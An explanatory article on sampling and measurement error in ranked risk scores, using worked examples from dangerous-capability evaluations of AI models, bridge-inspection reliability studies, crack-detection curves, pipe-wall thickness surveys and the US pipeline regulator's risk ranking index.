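# Uncertainty and sampling error in ranked risk scores, from engineering inspection to capability evaluations of AI models

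## What a ranked risk score is and what its error means

A ranked risk score is a number that an inspector or evaluator assigns to each item in a group to sort the items by risk. Engineers score pipelines, bridges and pressure vessels this way to decide which to inspect or repair first. Companies and government bodies that test artificial intelligence (AI) models score them with capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests tasks that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. Every such score is an estimate, because the inspector or evaluator checks only some of the possible cases and uses instruments or graders that make mistakes. Repeating the work would give somewhat different scores and perhaps a different order.

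The figures in both tables below are invented.

| Rank | Pipeline system | Index score (0–100, higher is riskier) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | 72.4 |
| 2 | Birch | 71.8 |
| 3 | Cedar | 66.0 |
| 4 | Dogwood | 58.3 |
| 5 | Elm | 41.2 |

| Rank | AI model | Dangerous tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model A | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| 2 | Model B | 54 of 100 (54%) |
| 3 | Model C | 45 of 100 (45%) |
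| 4 | Model D | 31 of 100 (31%) |
| 5 | Model E | 0 of 100 (0%) |

Alder leads Birch by 0.6 points, but a reader can't tell from the table whether a second inspection would reproduce that lead. The score adds up points for things like coating condition and wall thickness, and the table omits how many readings those points are based on and how much two inspectors would differ. A pipeline regulator's real index has the same problem. A reader can say more about Model A's six-point lead over Model B, because the table gives the number of tasks. If each model attempted its own 100 tasks, drawn at random from one large pool, two models of equal ability would differ by six points or more about four times in ten, so the gap is weak evidence that A is the more dangerous model.

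### Three claims and the evidence for each

People use tables like these to claim that one item is riskier than another, that an item lies below a threshold, or that a danger is absent. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for a leading machine-learning conference, lists claims about thresholds separately from claims that a worrying capability is absent.

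To claim that Model A is riskier than Model B, an evaluator needs the difference between their scores and the error in that difference. The claim doesn't depend on how close either model is to any limit, so it can be true when both are harmless or both are alarming.

A threshold claim compares one item with a fixed line. Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete half of these tasks, and Model C completed 45 out of 100. A model with a true rate of 50% would complete 45 or fewer in about 18% of tests, so the evaluator can't conclude from the score alone that C's true rate is below the line, and has to estimate how high that rate could plausibly be.

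Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder still. Model E completed no tasks, but a model that can complete 2% of such tasks would also complete none in about 13% of tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a harm appears in one response in a hundred, an evaluator must run 299 prompts to keep the chance of missing it below 5%. Kaur adds that the test inputs must also resemble what the model will meet in use, and that passing must reflect a property of the model that holds beyond the particular prompts in the test. Similarly, a clean report from a pipeline inspection tool that cannot detect cracks is no evidence that the pipeline has none.

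The tests behind these claims also start from different assumptions. *Replication of null results* explains that a test for a difference assumes there is no effect and checks whether the data contradict this. A test for practical equality assumes an effect big enough to matter and does the same check. If there is too little data to contradict either assumption, neither claim is supported.

### What the score is an estimate of

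Error is measured against a true value, which statisticians call the estimand. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US drug regulator's version of an international guideline, distinguishes the estimand from the estimator (the method of calculation) and the estimate (the resulting number). Under the guideline, researchers should define the estimand before the trial starts.

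*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) applies this to AI. It says an evaluator has to specify what to measure, over which population of cases, how to acquire and handle the data, and how to combine the measurements into one figure. The method of combining them can reverse a ranking. Suppose Model X scores 3 out of 10 for dangerous detail on each of ten runs, while Model Y scores 1 on nine runs and 9 on the tenth. X has the higher average (3 against 1.8), but Y has the higher maximum (9 against 3). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that the maximum may deserve more weight for dangerous capabilities, since a single dangerous answer can do serious damage. More data can't settle which ranking to use, because the average and the maximum measure different things.

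Sampling error is the difference between an estimate and the true value that arises because the inspector observed only some of the possible cases, such as 40 kilometres of a 400-kilometre line or 100 tasks from a large pool. Measurement error is the difference between a reading and the true value that comes from the inspector, instrument or grader, as when two technicians gauge the same spot and write down different thicknesses. *Measuring the Accuracy of Enumerative Surveys*, a US Census Bureau working paper, includes both sampling and non-sampling errors in the total error of a published figure, so an inspector who reports only sampling error understates the total.

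Bias is error in the same direction each time. If a gauge reads half a millimetre too thick, every pipe looks safer than it is, and taking more readings does not reduce the error. A bias shared by all items may not change their order, but it can still lead to a wrong conclusion about whether an item passes a threshold. The order can also change if the bias affects only one item, such as when a grader misreads one model's style of answer.

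Unbiased scores can still produce the wrong ranking. Binette and Reiter trained two simple predictors of Californian house prices on random samples of 2,000 census areas. They chose between them by cross-validation, a standard technique that estimates a predictor's error by holding out data points in turn. The estimates were nearly unbiased, and one predictor was far better than the other, with an average squared error of 0.553 against 4.02. Yet over 50,000 repetitions, cross-validation favoured the worse predictor 75.3% of the time, a mistake Binette and Reiter call a rank reversal.

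### Sampling error after a complete inspection

An operator who has inspected every metre of all five pipelines has no sampling error when describing only those pipelines at the time of inspection. The same is true of an evaluator who has used every question in a benchmark (a fixed, reusable set of test questions) and is describing only the results on those questions. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of data on all 50 US states. If the question is how the average outcome differed between two groups of those states at the time the data cover, the data contain the answer, and its sampling error is zero.

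Risk scores are usually used to judge cases that have not been observed. An operator wants to know which line will leak next, and a regulator wants to know what a model will do with requests that nobody has written yet. Deming and Stephan (1941), in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, argued that a census is a complete inventory of a population on one date, but only a sample for anyone who wants to generalize or act, because the data describe the past and the decision concerns the future. The superpopulation is the larger set of possible cases from which the analyst treats the observed ones as drawn. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this idea to AI by supposing that a test's questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen pool. The average score over that pool represents the skill that the test is meant to measure.

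NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication of the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy, a model's expected performance on the fixed questions of a test, from generalized accuracy, its expected performance on the wider set of similar questions. NIST's analysts compared 22 language models and got wider intervals for generalized accuracy, because these also account for uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the test. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, in which case the results support ranking one model above the other on that test but not on the underlying skill.

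Abadie and colleagues object that researchers often report sampling errors out of habit, without being able to describe the population they have in mind, so their method ends up determining their question. They want researchers to say what they are trying to estimate before they choose a method. They also give another reason why uncertainty can remain after every unit has been counted. If the question is what an intervention would change, we can observe only one of each unit's two possible outcomes. For example, once a pipeline has been recoated, we can't observe how it would have fared with the old coating.

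The assumption of randomness is also partly false, because test authors choose questions deliberately and nobody selected the five pipelines at random. The superpopulation calculation is still the better default for a risk score, since the alternative treats next year's cases as copies of last year's. But the calculation covers only cases that resemble the observed ones, so it doesn't account for a new kind of attack or a corrosion mechanism that the inspection never encountered.

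### From a standard error to a test

The standard error puts a size on sampling error. It is the standard deviation that an estimate would show if someone repeated the whole study many times. Statistics Done Wrong's *When differences in significance aren’t significant differences* contrasts it with the ordinary standard deviation, which describes the scatter of the data themselves. For a proportion p observed over n independent cases, the standard error is approximately

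√(p(1 − p)/n).

Model A completed 60% of 100 tasks, so p = 0.6, n = 100, and the standard error is √(0.24/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. Four times as many tasks would halve it. Model E completed none, so p = 0 and the formula gives an error of zero. That is wrong, because failing 100 tasks doesn't prove that the model would fail every task. Very small tests and scores near 0% or 100% need other methods.

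Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, which for Model A runs from 50.4% to 69.6%. The 95% is how often intervals computed this way would contain the true value if the study were repeated many times. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true value, and that it holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation hold.

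Comparing two scores requires the standard error of the difference between them. If the estimates are independent, this is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 7.0 points for A and B. The 95% interval for A's six-point lead therefore runs from about −8 to +20 points, so the data are compatible with B being the more capable model by up to about 8 points.

Analysts use a significance test to check whether a gap is larger than chance would usually produce if there were no true difference. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true difference and every other assumption were correct. For A and B, the p-value is about 0.39. By convention, analysts call a difference significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, a cut-off they should fix in advance.

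Power is the probability that a study will detect a true difference of a stated size. If A's true rate is 60% and B's is 54%, a test with 100 tasks per model has a power of about 14%. To reach the usual 80%, the evaluator would need roughly 1,100 tasks per model.

### Three misreadings

Trained people often misread these quantities. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 surveys with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found widespread errors in every group. The surveys differed too much to yield one overall error rate. Three of the errors are especially harmful to rankings.

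**Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant.** Model A's interval runs from 50.4% to 69.6% and Model C's from 35.2% to 54.8%, yet the test of the 15-point gap gives a p-value of about 0.03. Greenland and colleagues give another example, with intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 and again a p-value of 0.03. When two standard errors are equal, the intervals separate only once the gap exceeds 3.9 of them, but the gap is already significant at 2.8, because independent errors partly cancel. If two independent 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant. However, Schenker and Gentleman (2001) showed in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap* that checking for overlap misses true differences more often than the standard test does, so an inspector who relies on it will call too many items equal.

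A non-significant result, such as the p-value of 0.39 for A and B, does not prove that the two are equal. The study had 14% power, so it was likely to come out non-significant even if the six-point difference was real. Several non-significant results can also be significant when combined. Greenland and colleagues note that five studies with a p-value of 0.10 each give a combined p-value of about 0.01.

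Someone who wants to claim that two items are practically equal has to test for it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend two one-sided tests. The analyst states the largest difference that would not matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. They do if the 90% interval for the difference fits inside the stated bounds. If the bounds are five points either way, the interval for A and B, about −5.5 to +17.5, does not fit, so the comparison is inconclusive and should be reported that way. The choice of bounds is a judgement, as Tomek and colleagues concede, and they say the analyst should state and defend it openly.

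*Null regions* reduces such a test to checking whether the confidence interval lies entirely outside the values that would make the claim false. The same check works for a threshold. Model C's interval reaches 54.8%, so the claim that C lies below the 50% limit does not yet pass.

**A statistically significant gap can be small.** Significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. With 50,000 tasks per model, a score of 60% against 59% would give a p-value near 0.001, but few people would choose safeguards or schedule repairs because of a one-point difference. In an invented example from Miller, "Galleon" beats "Dreadnought" by 2.5 points on a mathematics test of 5,000 questions and loses by 3.1 points on a programming test of 164. Only the smaller gap is significant. Judging whether 2.5 points matters requires knowing what the tasks are and what consequences an extra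 success would have.

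## How much inspection readings vary between inspectors, instruments and sampled areas

Engineers can measure how far inspectors disagree by sending many of them to the same structure. The United States has had national standards for bridge inspection since 1971, but the first comprehensive study of the reliability of visual inspection came thirty years later. Moore, Phares and colleagues (2001) conducted it for the Federal Highway Administration and reported it in *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges*. In the study, 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven test bridges: six routine inspections, two in-depth inspections and two under their own state's procedures. They all had the same tools, and most said the routine tasks resembled their normal work.

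On a routine inspection, an American bridge inspector rates the deck, the superstructure (the girders that carry the deck) and the substructure (the piers and abutments) each from 0 (worst) to 9 (best). An 8 means the inspector noted no problems, and a 5 means the main structural parts are sound but may have some cracking or minor loss of material.

Forty-eight inspectors gave one deck five different ratings. One inspector gave it a 2, sixteen a 4, twenty a 5, nine a 6 and two a 7. The standard deviation was 0.94 points, the highest in the study, and the lowest for any component was 0.53. Inspectors gave each of the 18 components between four and five different ratings on average, and six at most.

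Staff at the agency's test centre had also assigned each component a reference rating, and 58% of the inspectors' ratings differed from it. Because the reference ratings could be wrong, Moore and colleagues repeated the count without them. They counted each component's most common rating as correct, which is the most generous choice of a single correct rating, and 48% of ratings were still wrong. Some components may lie on the border between two ratings. If two adjacent ratings can both count as correct, at least 19% were wrong.

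Even the average of 44 to 49 ratings differed significantly from the reference in 14 of the 18 cases, which suggests that the inspectors shared some errors. They tended to avoid both ends of the scale. On average, they rated components in poorer condition 0.55 points too high and those in better condition 0.25 points too low, so the typical gap between good and bad components shrank by about 0.8 points. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because the researchers sorted the components by their reference ratings, and any error in those ratings would also produce it.

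To predict how much ratings would vary among inspectors in general, Moore and colleagues subtracted the reference rating from every individual rating, pooled the differences and fitted a normal distribution, which had a standard deviation of 0.95 points. They concluded that about 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average for a bridge and 95% within two.

### What a gap between two bridges is worth

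Suppose one inspector rates a bridge 6 and another rates a second bridge 4. If each rating has a standard deviation of one point and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. The two-point gap is about 1.4 standard deviations, which gives a p-value of about 0.16. The gap would have to be about 2.8 points to be significant at the 5% level.

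The result depends somewhat on which standard deviation the analyst uses. The pooled figure of 0.95 points includes errors that all inspectors made on a particular component. The scatter among inspectors rating the same component was smaller, about 0.8 points when combined over all 18 components. The larger figure is better for judging which bridge is in worse condition, because a shared error can also put two bridges in the wrong order.

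| Who rates the two bridges | Standard deviation of one rating | Standard deviation of the difference | p-value for a two-point gap | Gap needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different inspectors, rounded figure | 1.0 | 1.41 | 0.16 | 2.8 |
| Different inspectors, pooled figure | 0.95 | 1.34 | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| Different inspectors, scatter on one component only | 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.08 | 2.2 |
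| The same inspector | 0.84 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 2.3 |

Ratings are whole numbers, so the gap in every row has to be three points. Most of the ratings in the study lay between 5 and 7, where two ratings can differ by at most two points. Ranking bridges by a single rating therefore separates the very bad from the very good but does little to order those in between.

The last row of the table covers the case where the same person inspects both bridges. Some inspectors are habitually lenient and others strict, and 83% of inspectors had average errors in the same direction for decks and superstructures. That habit affects both bridges' ratings, so it cancels out of the difference between them. However, a single inspector's ratings still had an average standard deviation of 0.84 points around the reference, against 0.95 for all inspectors together. Squaring these figures shows that personal habit accounts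 for only about a fifth of the variance, so using one inspector for both bridges only modestly reduces the error in comparing them.

Sharing an inspector can also make a comparison worse. If one inspector rates every bridge in the northern district and another rates every bridge in the southern district, the difference between their habits stays in the difference between the district averages, however many bridges each person visits. If habit accounts for a fifth of the variance, the difference in habits has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a gap of a whole point could come from the inspectors alone. The agency can avoid this by having each inspector rate some bridges in both districts.

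Averaging ratings from more inspectors reduces the independent part of the error. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, two bridges would each need ratings from about eight people before a one-point gap between their averages became significant. Moore and colleagues calculated that, with a standard deviation of 0.53, the average of five inspectors' ratings would have to be more than 0.66 points from the true condition for a test to detect the error. With two inspectors, it would have to be more than 4.8 points away, because two ratings contain almost no information about their spread. An agency with only two ratings of a bridge would do better to take the standard deviation from a large study like this one than to estimate it from those two ratings.

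### Cracks, loose bolts and hollow decks

The in-depth inspections tested how well inspectors detected defects in steel superstructures at close range, including one that they reached from a boom lift more than 15 metres up. On the first bridge, nearly all of them noted the failing paint and general corrosion. They missed small local defects far more often. Moore and colleagues counted more than 300 inspections of welds with crack indications on the second bridge, and only 12, or 3.9%, led to a correct identification. Seven of the 44 inspectors made all 12 identifications. About a quarter of inspections found the defective bolts.

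Observers noted that roughly 40% of the inspectors gave many of the critical welds only a cursory look. Inspectors who found cracks tended to get closer, change their viewing angle, use a flashlight and take longer. Some of these behaviors could be a result of finding a crack, which gives an inspector a reason to slow down, but this is unlikely to explain the use of a flashlight.

When the detection rate is this low, a clean report is almost no evidence that a weld is free of cracks. Suppose an engineer believes there is a 10% chance that a weld is cracked. If an inspector would find the crack only 3.9% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean report lowers that chance to about 9.6%.

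In another task, 22 teams estimated how much of a concrete deck had delaminated, meaning that layers inside the concrete had separated. They mostly dragged a chain across the surface and listened for a hollow sound. The test centre's figure was 19%. Only five teams came within five percentage points of it, according to the full report, although the Federal Highway Administration's short summary gives six. The teams' average was 13%, but the areas marked by at least one team covered 69% of the deck, so similar percentages could refer to different places. The teams disagreed about location partly because they were not allowed to mark the deck and had to record positions on unlined paper. Teams that drew a box around each hollow area also got much larger figures than those that traced its outline.

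In *Analysis of visual inspection data for a sample of highway bridges*, Bennetts, Vardanega and colleagues (2022) found similar disagreement when they sent a second inspector to the regular inspections of 200 randomly chosen bridges in England. The second inspectors noted 1,373 defects, of which the researchers could compare 988 (72%) directly with the first inspector's record. The two sets of scores correlated strongly, but a considerable share differed, some by a lot. Both inspectors were on site together, so inspectors who visit separately may disagree more.

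Practice has changed less than these results might suggest. In a note on a research project ending in June 2026, Caltrans, California's transport department, still called human visual inspection the de facto approach to finding cracks and corrosion on steel bridges.

### Probability-of-detection curves

A single detection rate such as 3.9% applies only to the cracks in that test. A probability-of-detection curve is more useful, because it relates the chance of finding a flaw to the flaw's size. To produce one, researchers prepare specimens with flaws of known size, mix in a larger number without flaws, and ask inspectors to examine them all. Each flaw counts as a hit or a miss. The researchers then fit a curve to the results, usually a logistic one:

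POD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁ ln a))),

where a is the flaw size and the data determine b₀ and b₁. A larger b₁ means a sharper transition from flaws that inspectors usually miss to flaws they usually find.

In an invented case with b₀ = −6.9, b₁ = 3 and sizes in millimetres, the inspectors find half of the cracks that are 10 mm long. Setting the formula equal to 0.9 gives a length of about 21 mm, which engineers write as a90. Because a90 is estimated from a limited number of hits and misses, the US military handbook on the subject, MIL-HDBK-1823A, adds a confidence limit. This gives a90/95, the flaw size for which the analyst can claim 90% detection with 95% confidence. If the standard error of ln a90 is 0.15, then a90/95 is roughly 21 × exp(1.645 × 0.15), or 27 mm. A smaller study of equally skilled inspectors would have a larger standard error and so a larger a90/95. A simpler demonstration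 test requires the inspector to find 29 out of 29 flaws of one size, and gives a pass or fail instead of a curve.

*Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) applied the handbook's method to bridges. The researchers built a frame at Purdue University that imitated a two-span highway bridge and hung steel specimens from it about 25 feet (7.6 metres) above the ground. The painted part of this test course had 70 cracks, between half an inch and 5⅜ inches long (13 to 137 mm). Thirty inspectors examined it from a lift, taking just over four hours on average. The best inspector found 60 of the 70 cracks. In a thesis on the same inspections, Campbell described the variability in performance as large.

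Eleven of the inspectors also looked at the specimens from the ground, as on a routine inspection, and found 4% of the cracks on average. Eleven inspectors also searched at close range for 18 cracks in unpainted weathering steel, which forms a protective layer of rust. They found 11% of the cracks on average, and six of them found none. The researchers dropped both exercises partway through the study.

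### Where detection curves mislead

The standard logistic curve assumes that inspectors will find almost any flaw if it is large enough. That assumption fails if something hides the flaw. The bottom flanges of Purdue's girders hid some cracks from view on the ground, and would hide longer cracks in the same place. It also fails if detection stays low across the whole range of tested sizes, as with the weld cracks in Moore and colleagues' study. Software may still calculate an a90 from such data, but only by extrapolating to cracks larger than any in the test.

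Detection also depends on more than crack size. Campbell and colleagues had to analyse painted and weathering steel separately because the detection rates were so different. The rate for weathering steel may not apply to real bridges, because rust gradually covered the cracks in the motionless specimens, whereas traffic on a bridge would keep opening a crack and exposing fresh metal. An inspector who knows that researchers have planted cracks may also search harder than one who has not seen a crack for years.

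Thirty inspectors looking at 70 cracks produce 2,100 hits and misses, but these are not independent trials. A crack in an awkward corner is hard for everyone to find, and a careless inspector does badly on every crack. An analysis that treats them as independent will give a confidence limit, a90/95, that is too small and therefore too optimistic. The pooled curve also averages over good and bad inspectors, while an agency typically sends one person or a small team, whose own curve may be much worse.

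The curve does not count false alarms, so an inspector who reported a crack in every specimen would score 100%. During the inspection from the ground at Purdue, one person correctly identified five cracks but reported another 22 that did not exist. On weathering steel, an average of only 28% of an inspector's reports were correct. Researchers therefore need the specimens without flaws to show how much unnecessary follow-up work comes with a high detection rate.

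At a detection rate of 90%, inspectors still miss one in ten flaws of the a90/95 size, and they will miss some larger ones as well. Even a sound a90/95 is therefore not the largest flaw that an inspection can miss, though it is often read that way. The detection curve also applies only to places that an inspector examined.

### Wall thickness and the spot nobody measured

Pipeline and pressure-vessel inspectors usually check for corrosion by measuring wall thickness at a limited number of points with an ultrasonic gauge. Suppose that an inspector takes 20 readings of a pipe and gets a mean of 9.8 mm. Some years later another 20 readings have a mean of 9.6 mm, and both sets have a standard deviation of 0.4 mm. The standard error of the difference between the means is

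0.4 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.13 mm.

Dividing the 0.2 mm difference by its standard error gives a t-statistic of about 1.6 and a p-value of about 0.12, so the readings don't show significant thinning, but they don't show that the wall has stayed the same either. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about −0.06 to 0.46 mm, and a loss near the upper end could be serious if the wall is already near its minimum allowable thickness. If the true loss were 0.2 mm, a comparison of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the inspector would need around 63 readings on each occasion.

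Measuring the same marked points again is cheaper. Much of the 0.4 mm scatter may be real variation across the wall, which cancels when the inspector subtracts the old reading from the new one at each point. If the two sets of readings correlate at 0.8, the standard error falls to about 0.06 mm and the same 0.2 mm loss gives a t-statistic of 3.5. Using one inspector for two bridges helps for the same reason, but the gain here is much larger because more of the variation is shared.

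Neither calculation accounts for a change of instrument. If the second inspection's gauge reads 0.1 mm lower than the first gauge would on the same steel, half of the apparent loss comes from the difference between the gauges. An operator can check for this by measuring a steel block of known thickness with both gauges.

A more serious problem is that pipes tend to leak where the wall is thinnest, so ranking them by mean thickness can put them in the wrong order. A pipe with an average wall of 9.6 mm and one deep pit is more likely to leak than a pipe with an even wall of 9 mm. Twenty readings, each covering a circle 10 mm across, cover about 0.017% of the surface of a pipe 10 metres long and 300 mm in diameter. If pits take up 1% of the surface, 20 randomly placed readings will miss all of them about 82% of the time. A 95% chance of hitting at least one requires 299 readings, by the same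 calculation as for Kaur's 299 prompts.

The lowest reading can be well above the true minimum. Suppose that thickness follows a normal distribution with a mean of 9.6 mm and a standard deviation of 0.4 mm. The lowest of 20 readings would be about 8.9 mm on average. The whole pipe has room for about 120,000 areas the size of one reading, and if their thicknesses were independent, the thinnest would be about 7.8 mm. Pitting widens the gap, because it creates a few very thin spots that do not follow the same distribution as the rest of the wall.

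Extreme-value analysis is a better approach to partial coverage. The inspector divides the surface into equal blocks, scans some of them completely and records the minimum thickness in each. The analyst then fits a distribution to these minima and uses it to estimate the thinnest point across all the blocks, including the unscanned ones. If the recorded minima average 8.5 mm with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm and follow a Gumbel distribution, a common choice for extremes, the expected minimum over 100 blocks is about 7.4 mm. This too is only an expected value, and it needs a confidence interval, which is often wide because the analyst is extrapolating into the tail from a limited number of blocks.

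The method also assumes that the unscanned blocks corrode in the same way as the scanned ones. That is reasonable if the inspector chose the blocks at random, but access often determines the choice. On the English bridges, Bennetts and colleagues reported that components most often went uninspected because inspectors lacked suitable access. Some designs left too little room to reach the bearing shelves, half joints or tops of beams. Foundations and waterproofing were buried, cladding covered some structural members, and vegetation blocked access to some walls. Taking more readings from the accessible parts of a structure cannot establish the condition of the inaccessible ones. An inspector should list these as uninspected, so that nobody who later combines the ratings into a composite index treats a missing reading as a good one.

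## How engineering risk scores are built and whether their differences can be tested

A composite risk index combines many records about a structure into one number. Its error comes partly from the records and partly from the choice of how many points each record is worth. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the US pipeline regulator, uses such an index to decide which pipelines to inspect next. PHMSA's *Office of Pipeline Safety (OPS) Risk Ranking Index Model (RRIM) Documentation* (2025) describes the version for 2026 inspections in enough detail to show how a score is calculated.

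### From pipeline records to an inspection date

The agency divides pipelines into units and groups the units into inspection systems, some of which contain only one unit. It gives each unit points, called threat weights, for nine factors that make a failure more likely. The product in the pipe is worth 1 to 6 points: 6 for crude oil or refined products and 3 for natural gas. Five factors are worth up to 3 points each: the length of the unit, the length of pre-1970 pipe with a failure-prone type of welded seam, enforcement action, recent significant incidents, and past incidents nearby in which the ground moved. Recent construction or a change of operator is worth up to 0.3 points, and bare pipe and ineffective coating are worth up to 0.2 points each.

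The agency multiplies the total by a consequence factor, which represents how much harm a release could do. Each mile of pipe has a weight that depends on its product, diameter and surroundings. The agency averages these weights over the unit, divides by 10 and rounds up to a whole number. A mile of medium-diameter gas pipe (8 to 20 inches) on ordinary land has a weight of 54, so a unit made up entirely of such pipe gets 5.4, which rounds up to 6. The two scores are then

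unit score = (sum of the nine threat weights) × consequence factor,

system score = (sum of the unit scores) / 4.

If this gas unit is short and gets points only for its product, it scores 3 × 6 = 18. If it is the only unit in its system, the system scores 4.5.

The lowest-scoring 25% of systems form the Low tier and can go seven years between inspections. The middle 50% form the Medium tier and can go five years, and the highest-scoring 25% form the High tier and can go three. The agency subtracts the time since the last inspection from this maximum and inspects the systems with the least time left first. A system last inspected four years ago is a year overdue in the High tier but has a year left in the Medium tier. The agency fixed each tier's share of systems because it wanted a steady workload, so a quarter of systems would still be in the High tier even if every pipeline in the country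 became safer.

Several of these rules turn small differences into jumps. If 9% of the gas unit ran through populated areas, its consequence factor would be 8, and at 10% it would be 9. A corrective action order, one of the most serious kinds of enforcement, is worth 1.5 points for the first three years and 3 points from the fourth to the seventh. With a consequence factor of 6, the unit's score goes up by 9 points when the order enters its fourth year, even if the pipe hasn't changed. PHMSA explains why serious violations get more points than minor ones, but not why older ones get more than recent ones.

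The agency also fills gaps in its records with default values. If a gas unit has no recorded product, the agency assumes it carries natural gas, and if the diameter is missing, it uses an average from the operator's annual report. The final score does not show whether its inputs were records or defaults.

The ranking also depends on how the agency combines unit scores. Before 2019 it averaged the unit scores in each system, and since then it has added them and divided by four. Suppose one system has a single unit that scores 100 and another has eight units that score 40 each. The first system scores higher under the old rule, 100 to 40, but lower under the new one, 25 to 80. A test of statistical significance can't show which rule is better, because the old rule measures the risk of a typical unit and the new one measures total risk.

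### Luck in the incident record

An incident is significant if it kills or hospitalizes someone, costs more than a set amount, or involves a fire, an explosion or a large enough spill. One such incident in the last three years adds 1 point to a unit's threat weights, and several add 3. Older incidents add less, and after five years they add nothing.

Suppose a unit has a true rate of one incident every five years and its incidents are independent. It can expect 0.6 incidents in three years. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, the probability of exactly k incidents is

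P(k) = e^(−0.6) × 0.6^k / k!.

The unit therefore has a 55% chance of no incidents, a 33% chance of one and a 12% chance of two or more. If we ignore older incidents, its incident weight is 0, 1 or 3 with those probabilities. With a consequence factor of 6, that adds 0, 6 or 18 points to its score. Two identical units would have different scores 58% of the time and would differ by the full 18 points 13% of the time. Counting older incidents creates more possible scores but leaves the range at 18 points.

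An analyst can test the incident counts directly. If one unit has had two incidents and an equally exposed unit has had none, the p-value is 0.5, because when two identical units have two incidents between them, both occur at the same unit half the time. If the second unit still had none, the first would need six incidents for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

The incident record is still informative. Suppose half of all units average one incident in five years and the other half one in twenty years. A single incident in three years raises the probability that a unit belongs to the worse group from 50% to 72%, and two or more raise it to 92%. A clean record only lowers it to 39%. Repeated incidents may also show that the operator failed to fix the cause of the first one, which gives PHMSA a reason to score them so heavily. If so, the incidents are not independent, and the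 test above would understate the evidence against that operator.

One incident in five years is a high rate, since it would give a unit an average incident weight of about 0.9, compared with an average of 0.42 in the High tier in the 2024 run. At one incident in twenty years, a unit has an 86% chance of a clean three-year record, so luck changes fewer scores.

When luck changes a score, it matters most near the edge of a tier. Eighteen unit points become 4.5 system points after the division by four. *Pipeline Safety* (2017), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the 2016 boundaries between tiers as 5 and 30 points. The boundaries now move with the scores each year, but the 2016 figures are a rough guide. The short gas unit would score 4.5 with a clean record, 6 after one incident and 9 after several. If it averaged one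 incident in five years, it would have a 55% chance of being Low and a 45% chance of being Medium. At the upper boundary, a larger system that scored 29 before adding this unit's incident points would be High 45% of the time, so two identical systems would be in different tiers about half the time. One could go five years without an inspection and the other only three.

Regional inspectors can recommend a higher or lower priority than the index gives, which may correct some of these cases. But they need to know which systems are close to a boundary, which a tier label doesn't show.

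### The 2017 audit and the checks that followed

When GAO examined the index in 2017, officials said they had used professional judgement to choose the threat factors, weights, tiers and inspection intervals, but they had not documented their reasons. They had run sensitivity analyses while designing the index but kept no record of them, and they had no process for checking it against data because they believed it worked well. The auditors also noted that the index favoured inspecting long pipelines. High-tier systems averaged 1,841 miles and Low-tier systems 49, and the Low tier held only about 1% of the inspected mileage. The auditors said that more frequent inspection of long systems might be desirable, but that the agency had not explained its choice of weight.

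GAO recommended that the agency document the design of the index and regularly use data to assess how well it set priorities. According to the tracking page for GAO's *Pipeline Safety*, auditors confirmed the documentation in 2019. The agency also revised most of the weights in 2018, using expert judgement and a statistical comparison with past incidents. It now runs a regression and a sensitivity analysis every year and compares the tiers on two measures of effectiveness.

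The table shows the old and new weights beside the latest results. An odds ratio of 4.6 means that a unit one step higher on that factor has 4.6 times the odds of a significant incident.

| Threat factor | Weight in 2016 | Weight in 2025 | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Average fall in unit score without the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product carried | 1–6 | 1–6 | 1.1 (1.1–1.2) | 54 |
| Enforcement | 0–3 | 0–3 | 1.3 (1.2–1.4) | 9.4 |
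| Land movement | Not included | 0–3 | Not tested | 7.0 |
| Mileage | 0–3 | 0–3 | 4.6 (4.1–5.2) | 6.5 |
| Significant incidents | 0–10 | 0–3 | 16.8 (13.2–21.4) | 3.8 |
| Pre-1970 welded pipe | 0–3 | 0–3 | 4.6 (3.2–6.4) | 1.9 |
| Construction or new operator | 0–3 | 0–0.3 | 3.6 (2.2–5.9) | Under 1 |
| Bare pipe | 0–2 | 0–0.2 | 6.6 (1.2–35.3) | Under 1 |
| Ineffective coating | 0–2 | 0–0.2 | 5.7 (1.4–23.7) | Under 1 |

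The intervals in this table are the only ones in the documentation. No unit score, system score or tier has one.

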